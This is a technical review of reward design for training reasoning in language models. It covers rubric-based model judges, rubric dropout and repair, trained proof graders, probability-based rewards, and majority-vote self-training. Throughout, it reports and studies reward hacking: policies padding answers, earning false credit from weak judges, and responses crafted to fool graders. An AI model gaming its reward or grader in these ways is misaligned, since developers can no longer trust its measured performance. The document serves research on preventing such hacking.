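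A judge's F1 can mislead because it counts every criterion equally and pools verdicts from different prompts, whereas GRPO uses weighted marks and compares only responses to the same prompt. A judge that is equally lenient towards all the responses in a group can rank them correctly despite a low F1, and a judge that makes few errors can rank them wrongly if those errors fall on the criteria that decide the ranking.

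Some of the best training judges were cheap. Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks cost about $133 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 45 cents with Gemma 4 26B. Averaged over all three subjects, policies trained with Gemma 4 26B scored within 1.0 point of those trained with the best judge in each setting. Grading with it cost 98.8 percent less than with the reference judges. Using the cheapest judge that was at least 80 percent accurate cut the cost by 99.7 percent, and the resulting policies scored within 2.7 points of those trained with the best judge.

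The cheapest choice lost 6.2 points on HealthBench's mixture of hard and easier questions, which isn't visible in these averages. The researchers also picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing how the policies trained with it performed, so a developer with a different task can't assume it would do as well. They never trained a policy with a reference judge because it would have cost too much, so the study doesn't show whether the more expensive judge would have produced a better policy.

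Both this study and the Scale AI experiments, in which a policy learned to collect false credit from a weak judge, found that very weak judges do harm. Their other results seem to conflict, but the studies measured different things. Scale AI tracked how much of each new gain was false credit, while Plesner and colleagues scored the finished policies and ran no separate test for reward hacking. They used the same kind of rubric for scoring as for training, so the scores don't measure anything the rubrics omit. Answers to the PRBench questions grew from around 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000, whichever judge supplied the reward. The added length could be useful detail or just padding.

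A test without a model judge also shows that accuracy isn't enough. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, trained policies with several rubric-based reward models that compare two responses at a time. The one that most often picked the response people preferred produced a policy whose responses included claims that it had followed its instructions. But that policy scored lower than it had before training on IFEval, where programs check whether a response follows instructions.

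### Training with two judges

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) first tried combining two judges during training by averaging their ratings. The resulting policy scored 0.307 on HealthBench, compared with 0.296 for a policy trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone and 0.338 for one trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 alone. Averaging was therefore worse than using DeepSeek alone.

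They then developed a method that takes the judges' uncertainty into account. Each judge reads the whole rubric and rates the response from 1 to 5. The method uses the probability that the judge assigns to each rating, and gives less weight to a judge whose probabilities are spread out:

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \text{variance of the rating}}$$

Suppose one judge puts 90 percent of its probability on a rating of 4 and 10 percent on 5. Its average rating is 4.1 and its variance is 0.09, so its weight is 0.92. A second judge splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4, which gives an average of 3, a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5. The weighted average of the two ratings is 3.71, compared with 3.55 for a plain average.

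The method also discards responses on which the judges disagree strongly, by more than 1.2 points in the medical experiments. If the second judge were split between 1 and 3, the gap would be 2.1, so the method would replace the response's reward with the average reward of the remaining responses in its group. The response's advantage would then be zero, and the policy would learn nothing from it.

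With DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as judges, the full method raised the HealthBench score to 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. Weighting by confidence without discarding any responses gave 0.330. GPT-4o-mini also judged the evaluation, which could have favoured the method, but the method still ranked first when GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, graded the same responses. On GPQA Diamond, whose science questions have known answers, the method scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, but the difference was not statistically significant over five training runs.

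The HealthBench gain is also sensitive to the discard threshold. In a test with the first pair of judges on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, a threshold of 1.2 points gave a score of 0.330. Thresholds of 1.0 and 1.4 gave 0.301 and 0.273, both worse than discarding nothing (0.314). The researchers chose the threshold using prompts from the same benchmark they later used to report results. The same threshold also worked for a second pair of judges, but a developer would probably have to tune it again for a new task.

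Discarding disagreements can't remove mistakes that both judges make, and Kohli's study of nine judges suggests that such mistakes are common. It can also remove a response when one judge has correctly noticed a danger that the other missed. A more direct repair worked well for one known bias, the preference for long responses. When Liu and colleagues added a length penalty to training with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge, the average response shrank from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and the score on the 1,000 prompts rose from 0.296 to 0.314.

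### Letting a program check what it can

Model judges make avoidable mistakes on mechanical criteria, such as whether a text stays under a word limit. Liu and Wang let their judge write and run short Python programs to check such criteria. The judge decides which criteria need a program and assesses the rest by reading.

Their reward also stops a response from making up for a broken requirement with good style. The rubric separates hard rules, which a response either meets or fails, from principles, which the judge scores from 0 to 100. The reward is

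$$S = \text{hard rules met} + \frac{\text{sum of principle scores}}{101 \times \text{number of principles}}$$

The second term is always less than 1. With two principles, a response that meets two hard rules and scores 80 and 60 on the principles gets 2.69, while one that meets a single hard rule but scores 100 on both gets 1.99. However, every hard rule counts the same, so meeting a minor one can still make up for failing a vital one.

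The system has two models with 4 billion parameters, one to write rubrics and one to judge. On average, it identified preferred responses more accurately and trained better policies than rubric-based models twice its size that compare responses in pairs. The advantage was clearest in instruction following, where programs help most with checking. Liu and Wang then trained the rubric writer further, rewarding it when its rubrics led the judge to the preferred response. This made the system more accurate at choosing between responses, but its rubrics agreed less with those of experts, which suggests that a rubric can get better at separating two particular responses while describing the task less well.

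Yu and colleagues' rubrics specify for each criterion whether to use a program, so the judge doesn't have to decide. Their method also prevents trade-offs more strictly, by setting the reward to 0 if a response fails any essential criterion. In the bicarbonate example, the response with the wrong dose would get 0 instead of tying with one that had the right dose. But if the judge wrongly credited the dose, the reward would jump from 0 to nearly full marks, so this rule increases the effect of the judge's errors on essential criteria.

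The researchers tested their grader on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 that should not earn credit. The table shows the grader's accuracy on the ordinary responses and how often it wrongly credited three of the four kinds of bad response.

| Version of the grader | Accuracy, ordinary responses | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Written to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
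| Model can see the target value | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program check | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Removing the program made no real difference on ordinary responses, but it mattered on the kinds of response that a policy might learn to write. Even the full method gave credit to 18 percent of the responses designed to fool it. On these responses, the error rate was higher for criteria that a program checked (21.4 percent) than for those left to the judge (13.7 percent). A misleading response can make the language model extract the wrong value for the program to check.

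This repair has some of the best outside evidence, because most of the benchmarks on which it modestly outperformed RLVR have known answers. But those gains came from tasks that were already mostly checkable.

### Leaving out criteria at random

Other repairs change the rubric or how training uses it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, point out that a fixed rubric rewards the same criteria at every step, and that some criteria, such as "uses clear language", appear in many rubrics. If a policy finds a shortcut to satisfying one of these, it earns the reward repeatedly. They adapt dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a neural network during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one part.

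At each training step, the method omits a random share of the criteria, keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same reduced rubric because GRPO compares them with each other.

On average, this doesn't reduce the reward for a trick relative to the reward for real quality. Before GRPO rescales the rewards, omitting each criterion with probability f shrinks every response's expected lead over its group by the same proportion. But the variance of that lead depends on where it comes from:

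$$\operatorname{Var} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k and δ_k is the difference between the response's mark on it and the group's average. Suppose f is 0.5 and two responses are each 6 weighted points ahead of their group's average. One gains all 6 points on a single criterion, and the other gains 1 point on each of six. Both have an expected lead of 3 under dropout, but the standard deviation is 3 for the first and about 1.2 for the second. The policy therefore gets a steadier signal from the response that is better in several ways. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation only as an intuition.

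Qwen3 policies were trained on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the policies on benchmarks whose prompts differed from the training prompts. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter policy's highest score and its average score late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Criteria omitted | Medical, highest | Medical, late average | Science, highest | Science, late average |
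|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout barely changed the peak medical score and raised the peak science score by about two points. It mainly slowed the decline that followed. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria omitted. With half omitted, GPT-4o-mini credited and Claude rejected 29.5 percent of all science criteria, down from 37.3 percent without dropout. In the medical runs, omitting 60 percent of the criteria did slightly worse than omitting none.

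Stopping at the right moment would have worked better than continuing with dropout, because the ordinary science run peaked ten points above the late average of the best dropout run. But a developer has to know when the peak occurs, and checking with Claude costs about 20 times as much as checking with GPT-4o-mini. Dropout needs no extra verdicts, so it is more useful as protection for a developer who might train for too long.

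Random omission works less well when several criteria in a rubric express the same requirement. If there are three such criteria and each has a 50 percent chance of omission, all three are omitted only 12.5 percent of the time. The researchers therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and omitted whole groups, which improved the reference judge's scores further in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

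All of this evidence comes from one reference judge applying rubrics, mostly with one run per setting, and the gains were not confirmed by people or against known answers. Dropout addresses a policy's reliance on particular criteria and the judge's mistakes about them, but it can't supply a criterion that the full rubric lacks.

### Attacking a rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a method meant to find missing or vague criteria before a policy can exploit them. In the paper's example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only for the name Paris, so an answer that says Paris is the capital but places it in Asia gets full marks.

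The method starts with a rubric that a model wrote from the prompt. An attacker model writes a response meant to satisfy every criterion despite a serious defect. If a judge gives the response full marks, another model checks whether the defect is real and serious. If so, a repair model rewrites the rubric. The new version replaces the old one only if the bad response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds that the valid criteria are intact. The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change.

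The team tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired responses in which one response was already labelled as better. The repaired rubrics favoured the better response 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for the original rubrics and 74.0 percent for the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7 percent when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing out the bad responses. The rubrics hardly grew, going from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on one benchmark, so the gain came mainly from better criteria rather than more of them.

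The benefit for trained policies was less consistent. The team trained three small policies on 2,000 prompts and compared them on five measures, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. RubricArmor did best in 13 of the 15 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-3B, it raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 15.6 to 24.3 percent, while the best competing method reached 22.8 percent. For the stronger Qwen3-4B, it reached 42.4 percent, compared with 42.2 percent for the best competitor. Because these win rates are adjusted for length, they are some evidence that the policies weren't just writing more, but the team didn't measure whether rewards and true quality diverged during training.

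RubricArmor uses the same model to attack the rubric, check the defect and repair the rubric, so it won't fix a mistake that the model itself makes. A model that took a lack of trials as proof of no effect, like the rubric writer in the ivermectin example, would not flag the answer "0.0 percent" as a defect. RubricArmor also searches only for bad responses that pass, not for good ones that fail, so it would be unlikely to catch a rubric that requires 150 milliequivalents of bicarbonate when 200 is also acceptable.

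### Updating the rubric during training

A rubric can also become outdated as the policy changes. Most responses may eventually satisfy the original criteria, or the policy may develop an undesirable behavior nobody predicted. Yu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their system, whose rubrics stay fixed throughout training.

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) add criteria to the rubric during training. A model compares responses from the current policy with responses from a reference policy, identifies differences that matter, and turns them into new criteria. The paper reports gains of up to 8 percent over fixed rubrics on several benchmarks, including GPQA, which has known answers, and tests that rely on model judges.

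*DR Tulu* (2025) applies a similar idea to research reports. A model writes new criteria based on the policy's latest reports and on search results, and the system drops criteria that no longer distinguish good reports from bad. The search results may include information that both the policy and the judge lack, which a second opinion from a similar model would be less likely to provide.

Updating the rubric addresses its faults, using outputs in which the policy exploits them as examples. But the model that writes the updates still has to detect the exploitation. If it mistakes padding for thoroughness, it may add a criterion that rewards more padding.

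### A trained grader for mathematical proofs

Mathematical proofs written in ordinary language are a demanding test of whether a better judge can repair the reward. They have no final answer to compare, and a proof can look convincing even when one step is wrong. But a proof should be complete and correct, which is a much clearer standard than an essay has, so the main difficulty is applying the standard rather than writing it.

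*DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025) trains a language model to grade proofs. The grader reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults, and scores the proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal error. DeepSeek first trained the grader on proofs that human experts had scored, and rewarded it for matching their scores.

That reward let the grader earn full credit for matching an expert's score of 0 on a proof, even if the error it reported didn't exist. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported errors were real and justified the score, and made the grader's reward depend on this check too. The second model's average rating of the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grader's proof scores stayed as accurate as before.

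The grader then supplied the reward for a policy that writes proofs. The policy also had to assess its own proof and earned more reward if its assessment was accurate, so admitting a gap earned more than hiding it. As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so DeepSeek had the grader read each new proof many times, used further checks to confirm the faults it reported, and retrained the grader on the resulting labels. In the last rounds, this process replaced human labelling.

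The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for university students. Human experts also graded its proofs on a separate benchmark, IMO-ProofBench. Competition problems and expert grading are a much stronger external check than a second model with a rubric. But the competition results do not isolate the effect of training, because the system also used a lot of computing power to write, check and revise many proofs for each problem.

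Proofs also suit this method better than most rubric tasks do. Experts can usually agree on whether a proof is valid, and when an error is reported, another model can check the specific step. An impractical research plan or an overly long medical answer has no comparable step to check. Even for proofs, if the grader consistently overlooks a certain kind of gap, repeated readings won't catch it. The automatic labels will then mark those proofs as correct, and retraining will teach the grader to keep overlooking that kind of gap.

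## Can reasoning be trained on reference answers without a verifier?

The repairs to judges and rubrics all keep a grader for the policy's responses, but several methods from 2025 and 2026 remove it and keep only the reference answer. The policy writes its reasoning, and the training code then measures the probability the policy assigns to the reference answer after that reasoning, giving a higher reward for a higher probability.

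In the 17 × 24 example, the policy writes out its working, and the code puts the reference answer, "408", where the policy's own answer would go. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a single pass over the text gives the probability that the policy would write "408" there. This method needs no program to compare answers and no second model in memory.

### Replacing a sampled answer with its probability

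VeriFree, the method that Zhou, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), starts from ordinary RLVR. Write x for the question, z for the reasoning, y for the answer the policy then gives, and y* for the reference answer. If an exact check pays 1 for the reference answer and 0 for anything else, the expected reward is

$$J = E_z\,E_y\left[\mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\}\right] = E_z\left[\pi(y^* \mid x, z)\right]$$

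where π(y* | x, z) is the probability that the policy gives the reference answer after reasoning z. The second step works because a quantity that is 1 for one answer and 0 for all others has an average equal to the probability of that answer. VeriFree uses this probability as the reward.

The two methods therefore give the same reward on average, provided that only one string counts as correct. They differ in how much the reward depends on chance. Suppose the policy writes two lines of reasoning. In line A, it multiplies 17 by 20 and by 4, adds the results, and then gives "408" with probability 0.8. In line B, it rounds 17 up to 20, guesses at a correction, and then gives "408" with probability only 0.1.

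If the policy samples one answer after each line of reasoning and a program checks both, A passes and B fails 72 percent of the time. In 26 percent of cases both pass or both fail, so the policy learns nothing. In the remaining 2 percent only B passes, and training favours the worse reasoning. VeriFree always gives A a reward of 0.8 and B a reward of 0.1.

If the policy writes A and B equally often, the sampled reward has a variance of 0.45 × 0.55, or about 0.248. Roughly half of this variance (0.125) comes from sampling the answer, and VeriFree removes it. The rest comes from the difference between A and B, which the policy should learn from. Zhou and colleagues prove that VeriFree's gradient estimate likewise never has a higher variance than the sampled one. The reduction is largest when the policy is unsure of its answer and disappears when it is certain.

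A change to the policy's weights can raise the expected reward by making good reasoning likelier, or by making the reference answer likelier after the same reasoning. The gradient has a term for each:

$$\nabla J = E_z\Big[\pi(y^* \mid x,z)\big(\underbrace{\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x)}_{\text{reasoning}} + \underbrace{\nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x,z)}_{\text{answer}}\big)\Big]$$

The reasoning term is ordinary reinforcement learning with the probability as the reward. VeriFree subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same question, so A gets 0.8 − 0.1 = +0.7 and B gets −0.7. The answer term resembles supervised training on the reference answer, but with a weight of 0.8 after A and 0.1 after B. If the reasoning wrongly ends with a total of 7 apples when the reference answer is 6, a high weight on "6" would teach the policy to ignore its own reasoning.

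The researchers trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, keeping only those whose reference answers had fewer than seven tokens. For comparison, they trained the same models with a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that compares each answer with the reference. The table gives accuracy in percent on two multiple-choice benchmarks covering many academic subjects.

| Policy | MMLU-Pro, before | Model verifier | VeriFree | SuperGPQA, before | Model verifier | VeriFree |
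|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| 4B | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| 8B | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

VeriFree did about as well as the verifier. Its lead of roughly a point at the largest model size could be due to chance or to other differences, since the verifier's reward also included penalties for bad formatting and for answers of the wrong length. The 8B policy learned in fewer steps with VeriFree, as expected from lower variance. In another run, a policy trained without any mathematics questions still improved at mathematics.

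### RLPR and longer answers

VeriFree has a limit of seven tokens because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks with length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a hundred-token answer 0.00003.

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, use the mean of the token probabilities instead:

$$r = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{t} \pi(y^*_t \mid x, z, y^*_{<t})$$

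If the three tokens of a reference answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies their product by five but raises their mean only from 0.54 to 0.55. A reward based on the mean is therefore steadier than one based on the product when a token has low probability only because the policy assigns more probability to a synonym.

However, the mean no longer equals the chance of an exact match, and it can stay high despite a serious error. Suppose one token in a ten-token answer about bicarbonate determines the dose. If the policy gives that token a probability of 0.01 and every other token 0.95, the mean is still 0.86.

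Some reference answers are also easy to guess without reasoning. RLPR corrects for this by calculating the same mean with the reasoning left out, r′, and paying only for the improvement:

$$\hat{r} = \min\{1, \max\{0,\ r - r'\}\}$$

If r′ is 0.6, reasoning that raises the mean to 0.9 gets a reward of 0.3, and reasoning that lowers it to 0.5 gets 0. All responses to a question share the same r′, so GRPO would cancel the subtraction if rewards were not cut off at 0. The cut-off gives the same reward to all reasoning that is worse than none. RLPR also skips questions whose responses all get similar rewards.

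The main experiments used about 77,000 questions outside mathematics. The table shows average accuracy in percent on seven benchmarks, four general and three mathematical.

| Policy | Before | Program | Model verifier | VeriFree | RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9 | 52.6 | 52.0 | 49.4 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.6 | 38.5 | – | – | 42.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.9 | 25.3 | – | – | 26.0 |

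RLPR beats a program verifier by 1.0 point for Qwen, 3.8 for Llama and 0.7 for Gemma. The RLPR team got the VeriFree figure by running that method on a model VeriFree's developers had not used, so the figure may understate VeriFree's performance.

Removing the correction for easy answers lowered the Qwen model's score on TheoremQA, a set of science questions that require theorems, from 55.4 to 52.7 percent. Going back to the product of probabilities lowered it to 33.5 percent, below the 41.4 percent the model scored before training.

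A separate test suggests why RLPR's probability reward works better than a program on general questions. People labelled eight responses to each of 50 general questions as correct or wrong. The researchers calculated how often each reward ranked a correct response above a wrong one, counting ties as half. Gupta and Joshi report that the program scored 61 percent, the model verifier 69 percent and RLPR's reward about 90 percent. Yes-or-no verdicts produce many ties, so some of RLPR's advantage comes from its finer scale. On mathematics, where answers are easier to compare, the program scored 95 percent.

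### DARL and questions with several good answers

Both rewards favour one wording of the answer. That does little harm when the answer is a number, but an essay question has many good answers. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, found that RLPR training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on WritingBench, a model-graded writing benchmark, from 66.3 to 53.5.

DARL adds a small bonus for answers that differ from the reference, but not by much. It calculates the mean token probability of the reference answer, r(y*), and of the policy's own answer, r(y), after the same reasoning. The reward is

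$$\bar{r} = (1-\beta)\,r(y^*) + \beta\,\Delta\,\mathbf{1}\!\left[\Delta \le \frac{r(y^*)}{\gamma}\right], \qquad \Delta = \max\{r(y^*) - r(y),\, 0\}$$

By default, β is 0.01 and γ is 10. If r(y*) is 0.8, the gap Δ may be at most 0.08. An answer with a mean of 0.75 earns a bonus of 0.0005, and one with a mean of 0.6 earns none. The reason for the limit is that when the policy finds the reference answer likely, an answer it finds almost as likely probably means the same thing. The method doesn't check this, so a plausible wrong answer can also earn the bonus.

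With Qwen2.5-7B, DARL averaged 51.3 percent on six reasoning benchmarks, and RLPR averaged 50.0. On seven others, covering logic puzzles, programming and writing, DARL averaged 46.5 and RLPR 37.0. VeriFree beat RLPR on this second group with 43.6, but which of the two ranks higher depends on the benchmarks. DARL also raised the Llama policy's WritingBench score to 71.6.

The bonus explains only part of the gain. When Huang and colleagues trained the Qwen policy without it as a control, the policy averaged 59.2 on three of the benchmarks, compared with 62.6 for DARL and about 52.8 for RLPR. Roughly two-thirds of DARL's lead over RLPR on those benchmarks therefore remained without the bonus.

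### Logarithms and the reasoning that disappeared

JEPO, which predates VeriFree by two months, deals with small probabilities by taking their logarithm. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, want to maximize the logarithm of the policy's overall chance of giving the reference answer, averaged over all the reasoning it might write. Samples do not give an unbiased estimate of that gradient, so JEPO maximizes a lower bound that follows from Jensen's inequality:

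$$\log E_z\left[\pi(y^* \mid x,z)\right] \ \ge\ E_z\left[\log \pi(y^* \mid x,z)\right]$$

For lines A and B, the left side is log 0.45 = −0.80 and the right side is (log 0.8 + log 0.1) / 2 = −1.26. A tighter version averages the probabilities of several samples before taking the logarithm.

Suppose one line of reasoning gives a long proof a probability of 10⁻⁴⁸ and another gives it 10⁻⁵⁰. VeriFree's rewards would both be practically zero, while their logarithms differ by 4.6, which is enough to learn from. But using logarithms also gives the answer term the same weight after any reasoning, so JEPO trains the policy to write "6" even after it has counted 7 apples. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this encourages poor reasoning.

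Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models on the MATH problems. On held-out problems, the tighter version of JEPO did about as well as reinforcement learning with a program that recognizes equivalent answers. JEPO also beat supervised training at predicting reference proofs in mathematics, though this doesn't show that the model can write valid proofs. Tang and colleagues accept that ordinary reinforcement learning works better where a good checker exists.

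Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared these rewards on the same 3-billion-parameter models. The table shows percent accuracy on MATH, first when the policy always picks its most likely next token and then when it samples.

| Reward | Llama, most likely | Qwen, most likely | Llama, sampled | Qwen, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
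| None (before training) | 17.1 | 21.2 | 10.8 | 16.6 |
| Exact match | 42.7 | 55.9 | 41.4 | 55.4 |
| Probability, as in VeriFree | 44.2 | 56.5 | 41.4 | 53.3 |
| Mean token probability, as in RLPR | 44.0 | 57.4 | 38.4 | 47.3 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 56.8 | 34.7 | 44.2 |

The choice of reward hardly matters in the first two columns. The logarithm does worse when the policy samples, probably because it penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that the policy spreads its probability over several plausible answers. *GeneralThinker* (2026) also uses the log-probability of the reference answer, as a more detailed signal than a yes-or-no verdict.

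Results were very different for long answers. On proofs, the policies learned almost nothing from VeriFree's reward, as expected from its mathematics. The log-probability reward made the reference proofs more predictable, but no more so than supervised training without reasoning. It also shortened the Llama policy's reasoning from 474 tokens to 9, and RLPR's reward had the same effect.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that even before training, the reference answer was usually more probable after shorter reasoning. This would explain why the reasoning began to shrink, but not why it recovered on short mathematics answers and not on proofs. Penalizing short reasoning kept it long but made the predictions worse. Tang and colleagues did beat supervised training on long answers, but they trained for about ten times as long, so a lack of computing power may be part of the obstacle.

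### Learning from demonstrations

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) introduces RARO, a method that needs only examples of good answers by experts and doesn't tie the reward to their exact words. A critic learns to tell the experts' answers from the policy's, while the policy learns to write answers that the critic can't tell from the experts'. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour.

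On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, RARO nearly matched RLVR. In mathematics, it beat the other methods without a verifier and improved with scale much as RLVR did. It also wrote better poetry than every method it was compared with, on a task where the probability of one reference poem would be a poor guide to quality.

RARO needs no task-specific verifier, but its critic is still a model that evaluates the policy's answers. The policy could learn to imitate surface features of expert work that the critic relies on. Training the critic alongside the policy should make this harder to sustain, but it doesn't guarantee that the critic learns to recognize correctness. The paper lists a more interpretable reward as future work.

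### What "verifier-free" leaves in place

VeriFree, RLPR, DARL and JEPO have no separate verifier, but they still need someone to decide the right answer in advance. VeriFree in effect uses the strictest possible check, an exact match with the reference answer, but calculates the average result of that check instead of running it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that DARL cannot be used on questions without reference answers.

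One benefit of keeping the reference is that, under VeriFree, the policy can raise its reward only by becoming more likely to give the reference answer. An opening brace or a page of gibberish, which fooled a trained verifier in mathematics, doesn't raise the reward unless it makes that answer more likely. Gupta and Joshi describe this as trading a model verifier's false positives for the false negatives of exact matching.

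Those false negatives can distort the ranking of responses. Suppose the reference answer is 8/5. Sound reasoning in decimals might lead the policy to write "1.6" with probability 0.9 and "8/5" with probability 0.05, while flawed reasoning in fractions leads to "8/5" with probability 0.3. The flawed reasoning then earns six times the reward. The code could add up the probabilities of all equivalent answers, but Tang and colleagues note that listing them takes a lot of work and may be impossible. When the VeriFree team added known equivalents for a set of mathematics problems, accuracy improved only slightly, so the problem may be minor for short answers. It should be worse for long ones, which have many more valid wordings.

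References can also be wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, 11 percent of the reference solutions in HumanEval contain errors. VeriFree is partly protected against wrong references that the policy gives a low probability. If the reference answer is incorrectly listed as 398 and the policy gives that answer a probability of 0.001 after any reasoning, all the rewards are close to zero and the policy barely changes. This doesn't help if the policy already gives the wrong answer a substantial probability. JEPO lacks this protection because its answer term always has full weight. The main experiments did not test any of this by deliberately including wrong references.

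A high probability also doesn't show that the reasoning supports the answer. An invalid argument that ends in "408" makes "408" very likely, so VeriFree has the same weakness as any check of final answers. Averaging over a long reference may add another weakness, because reasoning that only imitates the reference's style can make many of the reference's ordinary words more predictable. The benchmarks in these studies mostly grade final answers, so the gains don't show whether the intermediate steps became more valid.

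### Probability rewards or rubrics?

No published experiment appears to train the same policy on the same prompts with both a reference-probability reward and a rubric reward. The closest work is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which uses the policy's own log-probabilities to decide when to stop rubric training, but still bases the reward on the judge's scores.

Indirect evidence favours rubrics over probability rewards for long answers. Gunjal and colleagues' model scored 35.9 percent on HealthBench after training with rubrics based on reference answers, and 20.4 percent after imitating expert answers. If probability rewards do no better than imitation on long answers, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues found, they would probably do much worse than rubrics on medical consultations. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different models and measures.

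A rubric can turn a reference answer into requirements that many responses could meet, whereas a probability reward depends on the reference's exact wording. This difference matters little when answers are only a few words long, and the probability reward then has the advantage of avoiding a judge's mistakes.

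## Can reasoning be trained with no correct answers at all?

VeriFree and RLPR need no verifier, but they still need a reference answer for every question. Other methods drop the reference answer too and compute the reward from the policy's own outputs. In 2025, several policies trained this way improved at mathematics almost as much as policies trained with correct answers. Since a self-generated reward adds no outside information about which answers are right, training may make the policy more reliable at using an ability it already has rather than teach it a new one.

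### Voting, confidence and entropy

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, use a vote. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning. The policy answers each question many times, and the most common final answer takes the place of the answer key. If a₁ to a_N are the final answers, response i gets the reward

$$r_i = \mathbf{1}\left[a_i = \text{most common of } a_1,\ldots,a_N\right]$$

The researchers sampled 64 responses per question for the vote and used 32 of them for training with GRPO. They trained on a benchmark's questions without the answers, then tested the policy on the same questions.

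Intuitor, which Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewards confidence. "Self-certainty" measures how far the policy's next-token probabilities p_t are from a uniform distribution U over its vocabulary V, averaged over the response y:

$$u(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{|y|\,|V|}\sum_{t}\sum_{j \in V} \log\big(|V|\,p_t(j)\big)$$

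Entropy minimization also rewards confidence, but measures it by entropy, which is high when the model is undecided between many tokens:

$$r(y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t H(p_t), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{j} p(j)\log p(j)$$

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens. If each token has a probability of 25 percent, self-certainty is 0 and entropy is 1.39. If one has 97 percent and the others have 1 percent each, self-certainty is 2.08 and entropy is 0.17. These figures are the same whichever token gets the 97 percent, so a policy that assigns high probability to a wrong answer gets the same reward as one that assigns the same probability to the right answer.

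### What a majority vote reinforces

Suppose the policy answers 17 × 24 eight times and five answers agree. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so the five get an advantage of +0.77 and the other three get −1.29. The table compares these advantages with those from an exact check, both when the majority is right and when it is wrong.

| Majority | Answer | Responses | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from an exact check |
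|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 408 | 5 | +0.77 | +0.77 |
| Right | 398 | 2 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| Right | 418 | 1 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| Wrong | 398 | 5 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | 408 | 2 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| Wrong | 418 | 1 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

The majority vote gives the same rewards as an answer key when the majority is right, but if the majority answer is wrong, as 398 is here, training pushes the policy towards it and away from the two correct responses.

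He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where repeated updates lead. Let p be the share of responses that give the majority answer, and let β be the strength of the penalty for drifting from the current policy. If training on one vote continued to its optimum, the share would become

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With β = 1, the majority answer's share rises from 62.5 percent to 82, 92 and then 97 percent over three rounds. If that answer is wrong, the share of correct responses falls from 25 to 2 percent. A real update moves the model only part of this distance, but He and colleagues prove that training still converges on the initial majority answer, as long as the majority never changes. They call this "sharpening" and extend the analysis to confidence and entropy rewards.

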